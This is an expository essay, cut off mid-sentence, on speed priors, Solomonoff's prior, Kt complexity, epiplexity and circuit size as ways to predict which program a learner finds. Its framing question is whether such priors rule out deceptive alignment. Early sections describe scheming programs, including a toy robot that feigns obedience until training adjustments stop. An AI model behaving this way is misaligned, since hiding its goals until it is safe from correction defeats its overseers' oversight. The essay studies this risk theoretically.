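# Speed Priors and Minimal Circuits: Predicting Which Program a Learner Will Find

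## The question and the terms it needs

Speed priors and minimal circuits are tools for predicting what a learning system will learn. A learning system, such as a neural network in training, takes in examples and becomes a program that reproduces them. For almost any set of examples, a great many programs would do this equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. One way to guess which program the learner will find is to give every program a weight before looking at the data, and suppose that the learner will find one with a high weight. Such a weighting is called a *prior*. A length prior favours short programs, and a speed prior also favours programs that need little computation. A minimal circuit is the smallest network of logic gates that does a given task to a stated standard.

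The method comes from algorithmic information theory and AI alignment research. Computer scientists developed the earliest of these priors in the 1960s as part of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2018, researchers in that field began discussing whether training could produce a system that only pretends to have those goals, and whether a preference for small or fast programs would prevent it.

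### Many programs, one dataset

Suppose a learner sees 4 paired with 2, 9 with 3, 25 with 5 and 49 with 7. At least three quite different programs reproduce these pairs.

| Program | How it gets an answer | Answer for 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Returns the stored partner of the input, or 0 if it has none | 0 |
| Direct rule | Works out the square root digit by digit | 6 |
| Search | Tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until one of them divides the input | 2 |

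All three programs fit the four pairs, so the pairs don't determine what the learner will answer for 36. More data would only partly help. Adding the pair (36, 6) would rule out the search and the old table, but a longer table would fit all five pairs, and so would any number of stranger programs.

Trained systems have the same problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two goals lead the agent to different places.

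Learners do not seem to choose among such alternatives at random. Evan Hubinger gives an example in a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022): train a network to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then swap the colours. The network could have learned the colour or the shape, and by his account it always goes by colour. If learners have steady preferences like this one, somebody who knew the preference could predict the behaviour without running the test. The form of prediction is this:

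1. List the programs that fit the training data.
2. Rank them by a cost.
3. Assume that the learner finds the cheapest.
4. Read off how that program behaves on new inputs.

The prediction depends heavily on which measure step 2 penalises. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (Shavit, 2022) lists four candidates: the length of the program, the number of steps it runs for on an average input, the number of gates it would need as a circuit, and the longest chain of gates that have to act one after another. These measures rank the programs for the number pairs differently. With thousands of pairs to fit, the lookup table is by far the longest program, but it answers almost at once. The search is short but can be slow. For the input 1,018,081 (1009 squared), it tries 1,008 candidates, while the direct rule, working digit by digit, needs four rounds. Penalising only length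 may well favour the search, which predicts the answer 2, while penalising only time favours the table, which predicts 0. Some mixture of the two penalties favours the direct rule.

Step 1 is also harder than it looks. A fourth program counts up until the square of the count reaches the input. It is about as short as the divisor search, and it outputs 6. Nobody can write out every program that fits a realistic dataset, so people who make this kind of argument compare a few representative programs and hope they haven't missed one that scores better.

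### The assumption about the learner

Once we fix the programs and the cost, the ranking follows mathematically. Step 3 is a claim about a particular learning process, and it could be false. Shavit openly assumes that when two programs perform equally well, training will usually produce the one the prior favours.

Neural networks are trained by *gradient descent*. A network is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training scores the network's outputs on some examples, calculates for each parameter whether a tiny increase would make the score better or worse, moves every parameter a little in the better direction, and repeats. This normally changes only the parameters, not the network's structure. The procedure never lists programs or compares how much computation they need, so if it ends up at programs that need little computation,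 that is because its small steps tend to lead there.

They may not lead there. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that gradient descent can reach a distant solution, however attractive, only through small changes, and the gradient at each point must show an improvement in that direction. He therefore separates arguments about the path that training takes from arguments about the properties of the finished model. The four steps belong to the second group.

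*How likely is deceptive alignment?* by Hubinger makes a similar distinction between low and high path dependence. Under low path dependence, similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, so ranking solutions by cost is the right way to predict the result. Under high path dependence, chance events early in training determine which solution a run reaches. Hubinger cites a study in which researchers trained copies of the language model BERT further on identical data, and some of the copies then behaved quite differently on new tasks. Such differences are hard to predict from cost alone. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible, and he accepts that the truth may be somewhere in between.

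### Deceptive programs, and why researchers wanted a theory

Alignment researchers accepted this shaky assumption because they were worried about *deceptive programs*. Such a program performs well in training because doing so serves a different goal, and it would act on that goal once it judged it safe to do so. Hubinger and colleagues named this deceptive alignment. Carlsmith prefers "scheming", and uses it only for programs that play along to gain power later.

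Hubinger and colleagues show with a toy case why a program might do this. A robot moves on a three-by-three grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The developers adjust the robot only after the first two of five rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, the adjustment gives it the goal of reaching A, and it visits B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it visits B three times, so it achieves its own goal better by looking obedient until the adjustments stop.

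The example stipulates that the robot knows all of this. The paper gives three general conditions for deception. The program's goal must extend beyond the next adjustment, the program must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of adjustment to end. The grid shows that deception can help a program achieve its goal when these conditions hold. The paper treats how often training would produce such a program as a separate question.

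A successful deceptive program gives the same outputs as an honest one on training inputs, just as the divisor search matches the square-root rule. But nobody can safely tell the deceptive program from the honest one with a test as simple as trying 36. A capable deceptive system would recognise many tests, and the input on which it finally behaves differently might be one where it can do serious harm.

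Carlsmith gives further reasons to doubt that experiments will settle the question soon. Full-blown scheming requires a model that pursues goals and understands its own situation, so weaker models cannot exhibit it. Researchers can build a misaligned model on purpose and study it, but this doesn't show how often such models arise unprompted. The best evidence would be catching a schemer that arose naturally, but schemers are frightening because they avoid being caught. Meanwhile, developers have to decide what to deploy, and they will decide partly on theoretical grounds. An argument about how much computation programs need is attractive here because it could rule out deception in a system too capable to test. It would do so if every deceptive program needed more computation than some honest program that does the job equally well, and if training found the program that needs the least.

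Both conditions are far from certain. Carlsmith says that his concepts are imprecise and possibly misleading, and that he sympathises with readers who are unmoved by such considerations. He estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that ordinary training methods would yield a schemer when they produce a goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to be one. This is a personal judgement he made after weighing many arguments of this type, and he did not derive it from a ranking of programs.

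In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he wanted a strong argument that alignment is solved, and that methods that only seem to work in practice would not satisfy him. He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a task could be a program with goals of its own, a question well-defined enough to allow a proof.

A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free network of logic gates that computes an output from a fixed number of input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. To test whether exactly one of two bits is 1, a circuit can take their OR and their AND, negate the AND, and then take the AND of the two results. This circuit has a size of four, which is its number of gates, and a depth of three, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

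Christiano wrote that almost all realistic learning procedures involve a strong preference for simplicity, so he did not offer circuits as a model of real training. He saw little importance in the question itself, but expected that working on it would produce better concepts for harder problems.

### Program length and Solomonoff's prior

The preference for simplicity already had an exact theory. In it a program is a string of bits, and a *universal machine* is an idealised computer that can run any program handed to it in that form. Fix one such machine and call it U. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

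K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) among all programs p with U(p) = x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a 64-digit string that can be described as "32 repetitions of '01'". Most strings have no such short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

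The definition has two weaknesses that matter for any prediction based on it. The first is that the length of the shortest program depends on the choice of machine. On a computer with square roots built in, the direct rule might be the shortest program that fits the number pairs. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1960s that this choice changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can reverse the conclusion of an argument that depends on one program being a few bits shorter than another.

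The other weakness is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. If we run short programs and find one that prints x, its length is an upper bound on K(x). But some shorter programs will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever print x and stop.

Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. Feed the universal machine with coin flips in place of a program. Any given program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. *Solomonoff's prior* is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

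M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts only minimal programs, those with no surplus bits at the end. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains that M is useful for prediction because it counts every output that begins with x, and so covers all the ways x could continue. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits that continues with 0 and one of 13 bits that continues with 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so the prior gives 0 a probability of 8/9.

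Solomonoff's prior adds up the weights of all the programs that fit, rather than picking only the shortest. Hutter notes that the shortest programs dominate the sum, so that M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), and this is the usual reason for considering only the shortest one. But if many slightly longer programs share a behaviour, their combined weight can match or exceed that of the shortest program. For example, if eight different 13-bit programs all continued with 1, they would together weigh exactly as much as the single 10-bit program.

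Theorists regard M as an ideal because it makes a limited number of errors on any sequence that a program can generate, where an error means giving the true next bit a probability of one half or less. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the whole sequence. M then gives every opening stretch a probability of at least 2^(−1000), since that program alone contributes that much to the sum. The probability of a stretch is also the product of the probabilities that M gave to its bits one at a time, so each error cuts it by at least half. M can therefore make at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff proved a more general version for sequences that involve chance. If the true probabilities are computable, M's predictions converge to them.

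None of this shows that a neural network behaves like M, though program length is linked to the mathematics of statistical models. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) consider Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings of a model's parameters and weights each by how well it explains the data. They prove an upper bound on −log M, the length of the code that M assigns to n observations. Under certain conditions, the bound is the loss of the best parameter setting, summed over the data, plus a term λ log n and smaller terms. The number λ measures how simple the model is in a geometric sense, and in well-behaved cases it is half the number of parameters. The bound therefore connects a notion of simplicity for models with continuous parameters to a prior defined by program length in bits. It is only an upper bound, though, and it concerns Bayesian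 averaging, so it doesn't establish what gradient descent finds.

The formula for M does not include running time, so a 100-bit program that answers at once has the same weight as a 100-bit program that runs for a century. Christiano thought this created a real danger in Solomonoff's method, because a short program with unlimited computation could contain agents who predict well for their own reasons. Years earlier, Jürgen Schmidhuber had objected to the same feature because it helps make the prior impossible to compute. In *The New AI* (2003), he contrasts that prior with a speed prior, which is based on the fastest way of describing the data instead of the shortest.

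## Schmidhuber's speed prior: definition, algorithm and proven limits

Schmidhuber (2002) objected in *The Speed Prior* that Solomonoff's prior M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In a later lecture, *Speed Prior* (Serious Science), he said this conflicts with our ordinary idea of simplicity, which is related to how much work it takes to produce something.

The same feature helps make M impossible to compute, since we can't compute how long to wait for a short program to print x. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber compared using M to picking a running time at random from a distribution that gives zero probability to every running time a program could work out in advance. He thought any reasonable prior should instead give zero probability to unlimited running times.

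Schmidhuber's remedy was to postulate, in the 2003 wording, that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. He doesn't derive this, but in the lecture he appeals to the files on an ordinary computer, where most took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few took hours and very few took days.

### FAST and the Kt cost

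To turn the postulate into a prior, Schmidhuber needed a standard way of computing everything, so that he could measure how long each piece of data takes. Listing all strings in order of length would be hopeless, because a string of a million ones would appear only after about 2^1,000,000 others. It is much quicker to run all programs side by side and give short ones more time. Schmidhuber adapted a search method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin to do this, and called the result FAST. It works in phases:

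Phase i: run every program p of length ℓ(p) ≤ i for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps.

In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. In phase 11, both get twice as many, and the 11-bit programs run for the first time, for one step each. There are 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits, so in phase i the programs of each length together take 2^i steps, and the whole phase takes i × 2^i steps. Each phase therefore takes a little over twice as many steps as the one before.

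A program that needs t steps to print x will finish in phase i only if 2^(i−ℓ(p)) is at least t. Taking logarithms, i must be at least ℓ(p) + log₂ t. This quantity is the program's *Kt cost*:

Kt cost of p for x = ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps has a Kt value of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30, and FAST completes it in phase 30. Levin's complexity measure Kt(x) is the lowest Kt value of any program that prints x. Adding one bit to a program's length raises its Kt value by 1, and so does doubling its running time.

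FAST computes all computable strings at once, yet it prints each one as quickly as that string's fastest program would on its own, apart from a constant factor. This factor can be enormous. Schmidhuber's bound on it doubles with each bit in the shortest description of the fastest program, so the bound is more than 2^1000 when that description is at least 1,000 bits long.

The speed prior follows from the phases. Each phase takes roughly twice the time of the last, so the postulate suggests giving it half the probability. Within a phase, programs get the usual weight for their length:

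S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs that print x in phase i)

### GUESS: buying bits and time with coin flips

Coin flips can supply the program for Schmidhuber's prior, as they do for Solomonoff's, but here they also decide how long the machine may run. Schmidhuber called the procedure GUESS:

1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set the time budget to 2^i steps.
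2. Run the machine one step at a time. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the budget.
3. Stop when the number of steps taken exceeds the budget.

S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A program that has ℓ bits and needs t steps contributes about 2^(−2ℓ)/t to S(x), which is the product of two probabilities. The coin supplies the right bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). Supplying them also halves the budget ℓ times, so the budget must start at 2^ℓ × t or more. For that, the first heads must not come before toss number ℓ + log₂ t, which has probability about 2^(−ℓ)/t. Each additional bit therefore divides the contribution by four, with a factor of two because the coin has to land the right way and another because the remaining time is halved.

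GUESS is easy to describe, but its average running time is infinite because a budget of 2^i steps comes up with probability 2^(−i), so every i adds the same amount to the average. Schmidhuber had already used a similar procedure, with a cap on running time, to search for the weights of small neural networks.

### The exchange rate between length and time

For more than a decade nobody had worked out how well a speed prior predicts or how long it takes to compute. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, gave the first answers. They call Schmidhuber's prior S_Fast and compare it with a variant of their own, S_Kt, which applies the Kt cost directly:

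S_Fast(x) ≈ the sum of 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x) over the same programs

The sign ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. The two formulas differ only in the factor of 2 in front of the length, but that factor can reverse a prediction. Suppose program A has 20 bits and takes 2^30 steps, while program B has 40 bits and takes 2^8 steps. At a billion steps a second, A runs for about a second and B for about a quarter of a microsecond.

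| Program | Length | Steps | Weight in M | Weight in S_Kt | Weight in S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 2^30 | 2^−20 | 2^−50 | about 2^−70 |
| B | 40 bits | 2^8 | 2^−40 | 2^−48 | about 2^−88 |

S_Kt favours the fast program B by a factor of four. S_Fast favours the slow program A by a factor of 2^18 (about 260,000), not far from the factor of a million by which M favours it. Even if B finished in a single step, it would have less weight than A under S_Fast, because B's length alone limits its weight to 2^−80.

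The original speed prior depends more on program length than its name suggests. It penalizes length twice and time only through the logarithm. A program that is one bit longer has to run four times as fast to make up for it, whereas under S_Kt twice as fast is enough. Arguments that "a speed prior" would favour some kind of program, including arguments about deceptive programs, therefore have to state how much speedup offsets each extra bit.

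Dropping the charge for length altogether is not an option. Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that running time alone doesn't yield a probability distribution. We can pad any program with instructions that it never reaches, so infinitely many programs share the same running time, and equal weights for all of them can't add up to one. (Counting logic gates avoids this, because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates.)

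Filan and colleagues justify calling S_Fast and S_Kt speed priors by proving two properties that Schmidhuber had proved for his own prior. One is the postulate itself, which has a short proof for S_Kt. If no program can print a string within t steps, every program p that does print it has a weight below 2^(−ℓ(p))/t. The terms 2^(−ℓ(p)) add up to at most one over any set of programs in which none is the beginning of another, so the total weight of all such strings is at most 1/t.

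The other property is that slower programs' share of the prior shrinks towards zero as a sequence gets longer. Suppose a program of length ℓ prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps, and the slower programs all need at least g(n) steps, where g grows faster than f. The slower programs together have weight at most 1/g(n), while the fast program alone has weight 2^(−ℓ)/f(n) under S_Kt. The ratio of the slower programs' weight to the fast program's is therefore at most 2^ℓ × f(n)/g(n), which tends to zero as n increases.

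Because of the factor 2^ℓ, short, slow programs can still outweigh faster ones on realistic amounts of data. If a 40-bit program runs in n steps and its rivals need n², the ratio is at most 2^40/n, so the bound guarantees nothing until the sequence is more than a trillion bits long.

### How many errors the priors make

In 2003 Schmidhuber argued that S predicts well whenever the data come from S or from a distribution that S dominates, meaning that S gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution gives it. Filan and colleagues wanted a guarantee that required only that the data come from an efficient process, meaning one that runs in *polynomial time*. The running time of such a process grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length.

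On deterministic sequences, the number of errors that either prior makes grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. As in the argument for M in the previous section, each error at least halves the probability that the prior has given to the sequence so far. If a program of ℓ bits prints the sequence's first n bits in t steps, that probability stays above 2^(−ℓ)/t under S_Kt, so S_Kt makes at most ℓ + log₂ t errors on those bits. For S_Fast, the limit is 2ℓ + log₂ t plus a constant.

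If a 1,000-bit program needs n² steps to produce n bits, then over the first million bits M makes at most 1,000 errors, S_Kt at most about 1,040, and S_Fast at most about 2,040. M's limit stays fixed as the sequence gets longer, while the other two rise by only two errors each time its length doubles. Penalizing programs for running time therefore reduces accuracy very little on data like these.

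Data that involve chance separate the two priors. Imagine a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Somebody who knows this will always guess heads and be wrong on a tenth of the tosses. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on S_Kt soon does nearly as well. If the informed guesser expects L errors in n tosses, the predictor expects at most this many more:

2D + 2√(L × D), where D grows no faster than log n

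The surplus is at most on the order of √(n log n), so it shrinks towards zero as a share of all tosses. The theorem covers any source whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate to within a constant factor.

The proof needs a program for every string the source might produce. Filan and colleagues construct a decoder that divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per string, each as wide as that string's probability. The decoder reads input bits as the binary digits of a point on the line, and prints a string once the digits place the point inside that string's interval. Likely strings have wide intervals and so need few digits. For example, a string with probability 1/1,024 needs at most 12. Because the decoder also runs in polynomial time, S_Kt gives each string at least its true probability divided by a polynomial, which limits D to the order of log n.

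The proof fails for S_Fast when it counts the digits, because Schmidhuber's prior penalizes each digit twice. The guarantee therefore falls from the true probability to its square. For the biased coin, each toss takes about 0.47 bits to encode, and D can now grow by about that much per toss. The resulting bound allows the predictor to make avoidable errors on a fixed share of its guesses forever. Whether S_Fast actually predicts random data badly is an open question, though Filan and colleagues suspect that no bound like the one for S_Kt holds. Real training data are noisy, so the prior with Schmidhuber's original weights lacks a guarantee in the case closest to machine learning.

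### How long the priors take to compute

Schmidhuber's prior, unlike M, is computable, which he presented as its main advantage, but the known methods for computing it are far too slow to use. To approximate S_Fast(x), we can run FAST for k phases and add up the contributions. Later phases add at most 2^(−k) in total. A program that stores and prints an n-bit string x is about n bits long, so S_Fast(x) can't be much smaller than 2^(−2n). About 2n phases therefore suffice, plus a few more for accuracy, and the number of steps grows exponentially with n.

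S_Kt takes far longer to compute than S_Fast, although it has the better guarantee for noisy data. It penalizes length only once, and there are so many long programs that their combined weight falls off very slowly. After k phases, Filan and colleagues can show only that the missing part is below 2/(k + 1). To make this bound small compared with S_Kt(x), they need at least 2^n phases, and the number of steps is then doubly exponential, roughly 2^(2^n). For a 20-bit string, ignoring smaller terms, their method needs around 10^14 steps for S_Fast. For S_Kt it needs more than a million phases, and the last of these alone takes over 2^1,000,000 steps.

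Better algorithms could narrow these gaps, but no algorithm can approximate either prior closely in polynomial time. Suppose one could. We could then generate a sequence by writing down, at each step, the bit to which the algorithm assigns the lower probability. This sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so by the earlier theorem the prior would make only logarithmically many errors on it. But predictions based on the algorithm would be wrong at every step, so the algorithm could not be a close approximation of the prior. The same argument applies to any predictor that succeeds on a whole class of sequences, so no such predictor can be as easy to compute as the sequences it predicts.

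Approximating the priors takes less time on easy sequences, those that some program prints in polynomial time. That program's contribution keeps the prior's value high, and FAST finds it after relatively few phases. Filan and colleagues show that S_Fast then takes only polynomial time to approximate, and S_Kt exponential time. However, the polynomial bound in the proof includes a constant factor of 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. For a 1,000-bit program, that factor is 2^2000.

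Two obvious ways to make the predictor practical both give up generality. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a version of the speed prior that covers only programs of one fixed length, so the sum is finite. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk proposed another approach in 1989, discussed by Filan and colleagues, that fixes in advance how much of a program the machine may read and how long it may run. The resulting predictor runs in polynomial time but fails on any source that needs more than the chosen limits, whereas S_Kt does not require choosing limits in advance.

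### A test case: does physics favour fast programs?

Schmidhuber applied his prior to the largest dataset there is. The engineer Konrad Zuse had suggested in 1969 that the universe is the output of a computation on a grid of simple processors. If so, we can ask which program is running, and a prior over programs becomes a prior over possible universes. Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all universes and has limited resources. Such a programmer would use the fastest method available, so he expects us to find ourselves in a universe that is cheap to compute. He draws several predictions from this:

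- The universe will not get many times older than it is now. The probability that it lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n).
- Events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator, which is a program whose output merely looks random. Researchers might find its traces in decay data, or in measurements on pairs of entangled particles.
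- Large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would demand exponentially growing resources. In the lecture he makes a possible exception for adiabatic machines and for those that simulate quantum systems.
- Algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well in practice.

Not all of these predictions test the penalty for long running times. The claim about randomness rests largely on the assumption that a deterministic program computes everything, and anyone who combined that assumption with a length prior would also expect hidden patterns in the noise. The speed prior adds only that the generator is fast. The forecast of the universe's age depends on running time, but it also assumes that later moments take about as long to compute as earlier ones. Schmidhuber concedes that nobody could verify this forecast. He also accepts that failing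 to find the generator within any fixed period would not refute his claim about randomness, since the pattern might be hard to spot in incomplete data.

Hubinger uses physics as evidence against the speed prior. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* he notes that quantum mechanics is compact to state but notoriously hard to simulate. The central formula of the standard model of particle physics fits on one page. Physicists know many approximations that give almost the same results much faster, but he sees no sign that nature ever uses them. He doesn't count wave function collapse as such a shortcut, because on the many-worlds view the universe computes every branch and the collapse is only apparent. He concludes that a length prior predicts fundamental physics much better than a speed prior.

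A direct simulation of 300 two-state particles on an ordinary computer has to keep track of 2^300 quantities. The penalty for time is only logarithmic, but the time here is exponential, so the penalty under S_Kt is still at least 300 bits. S_Kt would therefore favour any quick approximation that fits our observations and adds fewer than about 300 bits to the program. Under S_Fast, the approximation could add only about 150 bits. For an object the size of a planet, the penalty would be more bits than anyone could write down, and either prior would favour nearly any workable shortcut.

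Schmidhuber and Hubinger therefore agree that the prior implies a universe without quantum computation that takes exponential time to simulate. Schmidhuber trusts the prior and expects quantum computers to fall short of what quantum theory predicts, while Hubinger trusts quantum mechanics and treats the implication as a reason to doubt the prior. A large, general-purpose quantum computer that worked as predicted would be strong evidence against Schmidhuber's view. Both arguments assume that the reference machine is an ordinary computer. A quantum computer could run the same laws quickly, so using one as the reference machine would remove much of the conflict.

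Physics is also an odd test of a prior for learning systems, which mostly learn about things far larger than particles. Hubinger grants that a speed prior may do well on these larger things. Brains, for example, have plenty of memory but perform each step slowly, so he expects the algorithms they learn to need little serial computation. More generally, he suggests that fast computation tends to save energy, so a speed prior may suit anything that evolution or design has selected for energy efficiency.

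### Limiting the observer's time

Speed priors penalize data that take a long time to produce. A more recent line of work instead limits the time an observer has to predict the data. The difference matters for pseudorandom data. A short, fast generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has low Kt complexity, so it is fairly simple under both speed priors. Yet if the generator is cryptographically strong, a time-limited observer without the seed can do no better than guess each bit.

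Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a pair of measures that capture this. Let X be a source of data, and consider every program P that can calculate the probability of an outcome, and draw samples, within a time limit T. Among these, choose the program P* that minimises

ℓ(P) + the expected value of log₂ 1/P(X)

The left-hand term is the length of the model, and the other is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the source, the amount of structure that an observer with time T can extract. The expected code length under P* is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that remains unpredictable to that observer. Programs that exceed the time limit are excluded, and the rest are judged only on length and accuracy, regardless of how fast they run.

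Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of strong pseudorandom generators, if they exist, has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers, and almost no epiplexity. In the example, the million bits would count as nearly a million bits of randomness, although they were generated from only 256 random bits. The theorem is also a problem for Schmidhuber's hope of finding a pattern in radioactive decay. If the universe's generator were of this kind, it could be short and fast, as he predicts, and its output could still pass every test that physicists have time to run.

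Deterministic computation can also create structure for a learner to discover. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this idea to markets. A risk model can learn from a deterministic simulator of financial crises because it receives only the simulated events and has to infer the regularities from them. If the model also received the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those events could fall sharply.

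Finzi and colleagues can't search through all programs, so they train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the training curve. The simpler estimate, which they describe as a heuristic, is the area between the curve and its final level. This area is large when a network keeps improving for a long time. A stricter method encodes a training run in which one network learns from another's samples. Its estimates are usually several times smaller but tend to rank datasets in a similar order. For data of length n, they can prove only that some sources have epiplexity at least on the order of log n, which is far below the growth they see in some natural data.

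One experiment by Finzi and colleagues bears directly on which programs a learner finds. It used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. They applied 48 updates to rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they improved slowly and kept improving, so epiplexity was high.

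The programs that generate the three datasets are almost identical and take the same number of steps. An exact simulator for rule 30 is short and needs only 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates per row. Its Kt value is therefore low, and either speed prior would give it a high weight, but the networks didn't find it. In a separate test with only eight updates of rule 30, a network learned to predict the result as well as possible. This comparison doesn't show whether the network couldn't carry out the longer computation, or could have but training didn't find it.

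## Circuit size and circuit depth as measures of cost

The exact simulator for rule 30 is short because it uses a loop. A Boolean circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for each of the 3,072 cell updates. Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. One OR gate tests the second condition, and the four-gate circuit described earlier tests whether exactly one of the two holds. Each cell update takes five gates, so the whole circuit has 15,360. Each of the 48 rounds adds four to the depth, for a total of 192.

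A circuit has a fixed input length, so one built for 64 cells can't process a row of 65. The textbook chapter *Loops and infinity* illustrates this with parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A single program with a loop can compute parity for strings of any length, but each length needs its own circuit. The five-bit circuit is the two-bit circuit repeated four times.

Circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, so together they can compute functions that no program can. Another chapter of the textbook, *Modeling running time*, gives an extreme example. All programs are numbered, and the correct answer for every input of length n is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No program can give the correct answer for every n. But all inputs of a given length have the same answer, so a circuit that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs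 1 is correct for that length, even if nobody knows which.

Computer scientists call this *non-uniform* computation. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) models trained neural networks this way. The input length is the amount of text a network can take in at once, and the network's parameters supply information that a short program need not be able to generate. A forward pass (one run of a network from input to output) also resembles a circuit because a standard network does a fixed amount of computation in each pass. Circuits are therefore a more natural model of a single forward pass than programs with loops.

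### From running time to circuit size

We can turn any program into a circuit for inputs of a given length if we know that it stops within T steps on all of them. The basic idea is to unroll the program's loops, copying each loop's body once per repetition. This is difficult because the memory cell a program reads may depend on the input, while a circuit's wires are fixed.

*Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* (Beame, 2008) describes the standard way to convert a program that runs for T steps into a circuit. The construction uses a grid with one row for each time step and one column for each memory cell. A program can't reach more than about T cells in T steps, so the grid has about T² entries. Each entry depends only on a few entries in the row above, so a constant number of gates can compute it. The circuit therefore has on the order of T² gates.

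Most of these gates only copy a value from one row to the next. Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, avoided most of the copying by first rewriting the program so that the cell it reads at each step depends on the step number and not on the input. This lowers the circuit's size from the order of T² to the order of T log T, and the depth is on the order of T. For a program that takes 1,000 steps, T² is a million and T log₂ T is about 10,000, each multiplied by some constant.

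A program that is fast even on its slowest input always has a fairly small circuit. A program that usually stops after ten steps but sometimes needs a million gets a circuit big enough for a million steps. A routine that the program uses on one input in a million adds little to its average running time, but the circuit needs all of the routine's gates. A penalty on circuit size is therefore closer to a penalty on the longest running time than to one on the average.

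### Most functions have no small circuit

Claude Shannon showed by counting that small circuits are rare. A function from n bits to one bit is a list of 2^n answers, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. To specify a gate, we choose its two inputs from the s gates and n input bits, and choose one of at most 16 operations on two bits. Then we choose which gate gives the output. This limits the number of circuits:

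number of circuits with s gates ≤ s × (16(s + n)²)^s

With 20 input bits there are 2^1,048,576 functions. By the formula, there are fewer than 2^652,000 circuits of 20,000 gates, and we can pad any smaller circuit to that size with useless gates. So fewer than one function in 2^396,000 has a circuit of 20,000 or fewer gates.

The formula counts the same circuit many times, since renumbering the gates doesn't change the circuit. Beame corrects for this and finds that most functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, which is about 52,000 for 20 bits. Oleg Lupanov proved that when n is large, no function needs many more gates than that, so nearly every function needs close to the maximum.

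The functions that people want to compute, such as addition or finding the shortest path through a network, are exceptions. The counting argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs a large circuit. According to *Code as data, data as code*, another chapter of the textbook, some functions have circuits of n² gates but none of 100n gates, and nobody can name one. Theorists suspect that multiplying integers is an example but can't prove it. This is a serious obstacle to showing that deceptive programs need more gates than honest ones. Building a circuit shows that a certain number of gates is enough, but for most specific tasks nobody knows how to prove that far fewer wouldn't also be enough.

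### A gate count is also a description length

Circuit size, unlike running time, can define a prior by itself, and the counting formula shows how. Let N(s) be the number of circuits with s gates. Give each size a share of the total probability, and divide it equally among the circuits of that size:

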